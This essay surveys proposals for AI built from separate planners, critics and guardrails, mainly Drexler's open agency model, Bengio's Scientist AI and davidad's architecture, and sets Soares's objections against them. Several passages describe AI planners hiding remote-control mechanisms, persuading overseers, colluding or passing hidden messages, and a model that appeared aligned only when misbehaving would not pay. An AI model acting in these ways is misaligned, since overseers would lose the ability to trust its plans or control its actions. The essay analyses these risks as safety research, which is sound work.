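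Experimental results are a better measure where researchers can get them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine learning research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human attempt to reach the same score, though the estimate is imprecise. The model could correct a bad guess because it saw each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas a judge of proposals has to decide before anyone has run the experiments.

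## Proposals to build advanced AI from separate planners and evaluators

Two proposals for advanced AI would also require judges to assess plans before anyone has tried them, but these plans would be much larger than a research proposal. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, proposed dividing an AI agent's work among many systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed building a predictor without goals and using it to block other systems' harmful actions.

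### The open agency model

Drexler argues against what he calls the unitary agent, a single system that makes its own plans and carries them out. In his open agency model, generative models write varied plans, independent critics help people compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.

His argument starts from how people use language models. A model produces different outputs in response to a prompt, and people discard most of them. A planner can work the same way, and because the prompt supplies its goal, people can change that goal by editing the prompt. A unitary agent might resist such a change.

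He accepts that a single agent suits driving or board games, but building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long period, and somebody has to be accountable for each part. He thinks merging planning, management and auditing into one opaque process would have large drawbacks and simplify nothing.

Drexler also stresses that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them. An arbitrarily capable AI system could fill any role, so dividing the labor doesn't limit how capable each system can be.

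Drexler expects this design to make imperfect alignment methods (ways of getting AI to do what people intend) more effective and their failures less catastrophic. Planners have to write out their plans because other systems must carry them out, and limited tasks leave less room for secretly gaining power. People can also keep correcting the system instead of having one chance to set its goals.

Suppose a company wants a battery factory within three years. Five models write 40 plans each. One critic recalculates each plan's costs, another checks the flood risk, and a third looks for ways the plan could harm people. The critics narrow the 200 plans to five, and the managers choose one. An agent then gets $3 million and six weeks to survey the soil, while another applies for permits. If the ground turns out to be soft, the planners revise the design or the managers switch to another site.

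One planner could add a hidden way to control the plant remotely, but it would work only if the critics missed it, the managers chose that plan and another agent installed the equipment. A unitary agent could design, conceal and install it by itself.

But choosing among finished plans gives the system little information about what people want. Choosing one of 200 plans conveys at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits, and choosing one of four billion conveys at most about 32. A factory design contains many thousands of bits, so nearly all its details come from the planner. A thousand choices between successive revisions could convey up to 1,000 bits, and written criticism could convey more. The critics' comments and the monitoring between steps therefore matter more than the final choice.

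### How Scientist AI would estimate harm

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI that would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is true. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and it could only give probabilities. They expect others to build agents anyway, so they also propose using it as a guardrail that allows or blocks those agents' actions.

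One part of the system, the world model, would generate many theories that might explain the data. Each theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The other part, the inference machine, would average the theories' predictions:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | theory, action)

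There are far too many theories to list, so a neural network would approximate this average. In the factory, for example, an agent might propose a new cooling fluid:

| Theory about the fluid | Weight | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| It is stable | 60% | 0.1% |
| It slowly breaks down | 30% | 1% |
| It corrodes the seals | 10% | 40% |

The average is about 4.4%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% would block the fluid. A judge that relied only on the most likely theory, which puts the risk at 0.1%, would allow it.

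*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats ambiguous safety rules in a similar way. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of a rule. It would also reject requests that assume something nearly impossible. If the assumed condition has probability zero, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits.

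An ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would record "the supplier wrote that the fluid is safe" as an observation and treat "the fluid is safe" as a separate hypothesis. That hypothesis could explain why the supplier wrote the sentence, but so could the supplier's wish to sell the fluid.

In the short term, Bengio's team planned to adapt an existing language model to generate explanations and estimate risks. Its long-term plan was to train a new system from scratch, because a model that imitates people may also have learned their goals.

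### Simulated guardrails and a safety theorem

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), tested guardrails over 10,000 simulated episodes in which a harmful action could kill the agent. A "cheating" guardrail, which used the true probability of harm, prevented nearly all deaths at a low threshold, but the death rate was high at a threshold of 10%. A guardrail that averaged over theories prevented all deaths at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones. Agents with this guardrail generally earned less reward than those with the cheating guardrail.

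Even with perfect estimates, the risks a guardrail permits add up over many actions, as they can with a shield. If building the factory took 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% risk of disaster, the total risk would be 63%. The threshold therefore has to account for how many actions the guardrail will approve.

Bengio now develops Scientist AI at LawZero, a Montreal organization that he founded. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a newer rule that compares releasing an answer with withholding it. The guardrail blocks the answer if

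log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) > *α*

where *p* is the predicted probability of harm if the system releases the answer, *q* is the probability if it doesn't, and *α* is the threshold. With *α* = 1, raising the risk from 0.1% to 1% gives a difference of 2.3, so the guardrail blocks the answer. Raising it from 10% to 11% gives only 0.1, so the guardrail allows it, although the risk rises by slightly more in percentage points. The rule is strict in safe situations but could be too permissive in dangerous ones, unless designers set *α* very low.

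Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, which learn to "care" about the effects of their answers because developers train them to please people.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause harm despite the guardrail:

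chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* · *R*

To get *R*, they group all possible predictors by their fit to the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards that coordination.

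These reasons are plausible but theoretical, and the limit is only as good as the values of *C* and *R*. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or questions worded to fool the predictor, all of which a guardrail facing a hostile agent would have to handle. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but gives no algorithm for it.

### Whether the judge must be as capable as the planner

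An evaluator that can assess a superhuman plan may need dangerous abilities itself. If the planner designs a new battery chemistry that no person understands, the evaluator needs enough knowledge of chemistry to recognize that the same equipment could make a nerve agent.

A common version of this objection comes from Nate Soares of MIRI. He wrote it in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* in July 2022, with some help and editing from his colleague Rob Bensinger. Soares was answering an imaginary version of Drexler and an earlier plan to split AI into separate services. He argued that either the services are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to pose the entire alignment problem. His words also appear in the comments under a related proposal as one of the "predicted objections from Nate Soares", where a reply mistakenly attributes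 them to "GTP-Nate", as if a language model had imitated him.

Bengio's 2025 paper accepts that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the trusted guardrail is equally capable and probably needs about as much computation. It also argues that a guardrail weaker than the AI it guards can't reliably block every harmful prompt.

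Drexler answers Soares that his own model never required weak components. Bengio answers that intelligence is dangerous only when combined with goals and the ability to act. The reason to use the untrusted AI at all is that companies are already building agents, and a guardrail could make those agents safer, even if having no agents would be safer still.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (known as davidad), accepts that the planner may be extremely capable but would require it to produce a policy that a program can prove safe, using a formal specification and a model of the world that people understand. Other AI systems could speed up the proof but not change the verdict, much as Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. The program that judges the policy therefore needs little intelligence. The hard part becomes getting the specification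 and world model right, and a commenter warns that a planner searching for an acceptable policy would also be searching for flaws in them. Dalrymple now considers the draft largely outdated but regards his later program, Safeguarded AI, as another open agency architecture.

He also concedes that his plan avoids the central problem, if that problem is building a system humanity could trust forever. He sees the plan as a compromise for a world with little time. Someone replying in the thread defines the problem more narrowly, as building a system that gains the new understanding needed for a hard task without killing everyone. An open agency would still have to solve that problem.

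These answers show that the separate parts don't have to be weak, but not that a very capable part will stay free of goals. In the same post, Soares argues that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen aim, including telling the truth. Bengio's team hopes to avoid this problem by training the predictor only to fit fixed data. Soares and Bengio's team disagree about whether a system can become extremely good at prediction without acquiring goals. The theorem makes acquiring goals unlikely only if its assumptions hold.

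### Rewarding the most convincing plan

Managers can't check every claim in a 500-page plan, so they will judge it partly by how convincing it is. Picking the top-rated of 200 plans therefore selects for presentation as well as quality, and the managers will probably overrate the winner even if no planner tried to persuade them. If the developers also train the planners on the managers' choices, the planners will learn to persuade.

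Drexler proposes that independent critics compare the plans, and he considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. But this rule can favor a bad plan that is explained well. Carrying out the plan in small steps is a stronger defense because early steps can test the planner's claims. A soil survey, for example, checks claims about the ground, however well the planner explained them. Small steps don't help when the harm appears only after the last one.

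Scientist AI would separate a planner's claims from the facts and would never learn from managers' approval. If this works, it would address the problem more directly than adding critics would. But a planner can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the training data to mislead the predictor, and they leave the problem of misleading questions to future work.

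### Collusion among the parts

Critics are useful only if they report what they find. A critic with the same aims as the planner might approve a harmful plan. Two copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages, since each can predict what the other will do. Keeping systems from communicating is also hard in practice, as OpenAI found when its models passed messages through an internal system during training.

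The reply mentioning "GTP-Nate" in davidad's thread argues that collusion among highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions natural to set up. davidad finds Drexler's case for this convincing but thinks making collusion fragile takes careful design and many systems. With two unconstrained systems, as in a debate between AIs, he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as they become more capable.

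Adding critics helps only to the extent that their judgments are independent, and real models' errors are substantially correlated. Those correlations measure shared mistakes, not collusion, but models that reason similarly would probably also coordinate more easily.

Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, which would make a hidden plan harder to sustain. However, the 2026 guarantee covers only a single predictor. It doesn't yet cover interacting predictors, including the setup the 2025 paper proposed for extra safety, in which one predictor guards another.

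### Competition from unitary agents

A single agent doesn't have to wait for critics or explain itself to other systems. If it is faster and costs less to run, companies may choose it even if it is less safe. Soares expects single agents to improve rapidly and end the world before people using separate services can prevent it.

The delay matters more for fast tasks than for slow ones. Two weeks of review add about 2% to a two-year construction project, and investors and regulators would demand some review anyway. But a minute of review could make a system useless for stopping a cyberattack that takes seconds. Drexler's argument is therefore convincing for factories and drugs but weak for fast decisions, including some that matter for defending against dangerous AI. He accepts that safety also requires preventing anyone's dangerous agents from succeeding, which may take a level of human coordination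 that is hard to achieve.

Separating the roles also takes more computation. On one task, Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator cost over 20 times as much to run as a single agent, although they also built a more ambitious program. A gate can use far less computation, as the probes on Claude show, but it judges a single exchange rather than a plan for a factory.

Bengio's guardrail could be easier to sell because companies could keep the agents they already have. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. A company that uses LawZero's predictor as a guardrail loses some speed and some of its agents' useful actions, even if LawZero is right that the predictor involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety because its honesty provides both.

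### Whether the parts of an agent stay separate

Both proposals assume that different systems can supply the goals, knowledge of the situation, planning and action that an agent needs. People already divide these up. A patient wants to get well, a doctor diagnoses the illness and plans the treatment, and the patient carries out the plan at home. Similarly, a web developer plans the details of a site whose purpose the client chose.

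People can also plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in, then buy better locks. This is good evidence that planning doesn't logically require wanting the result. But the homeowner has other goals, and a human adviser's private interests sometimes distort the advice. Training could likewise produce a planner whose own goals distort its plans.

Researchers could look for hidden goals in a planner by giving it many unrelated goals and checking whether its plans share features that none of those goals requires, such as extra access or steps that keep the planner running. If such features became more common as planners improved, that would be evidence against separability. The tests would have to include situations where the planner would gain from acting on a hidden goal, because Anthropic's Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when misbehaving would not score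 well. That model also supports Bengio's view that training on rewards can create unwanted goals, but it can't show that training only on prediction avoids them. Researchers could test that more directly by training many predictors from different random starting points and counting how many underestimate harm in a coordinated way.

Developers also need to know how much performance they lose by keeping the parts separate. One discouraging result comes from AlphaGo Zero, where combining move selection and position evaluation in one network added about 600 Elo points. Comparisons on long projects, with the same models and the same amount of computation, would show whether combining the parts also helps with the tasks Drexler has in mind.

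Finally, separate parts are easy to reconnect. The 2025 paper warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Even if each answer were an honest prediction, the whole loop would work toward the goal. Testing the planner and the critics separately would miss this, so researchers would also have to test complete systems and record how often users remove the checks, as many Claude Code users did.
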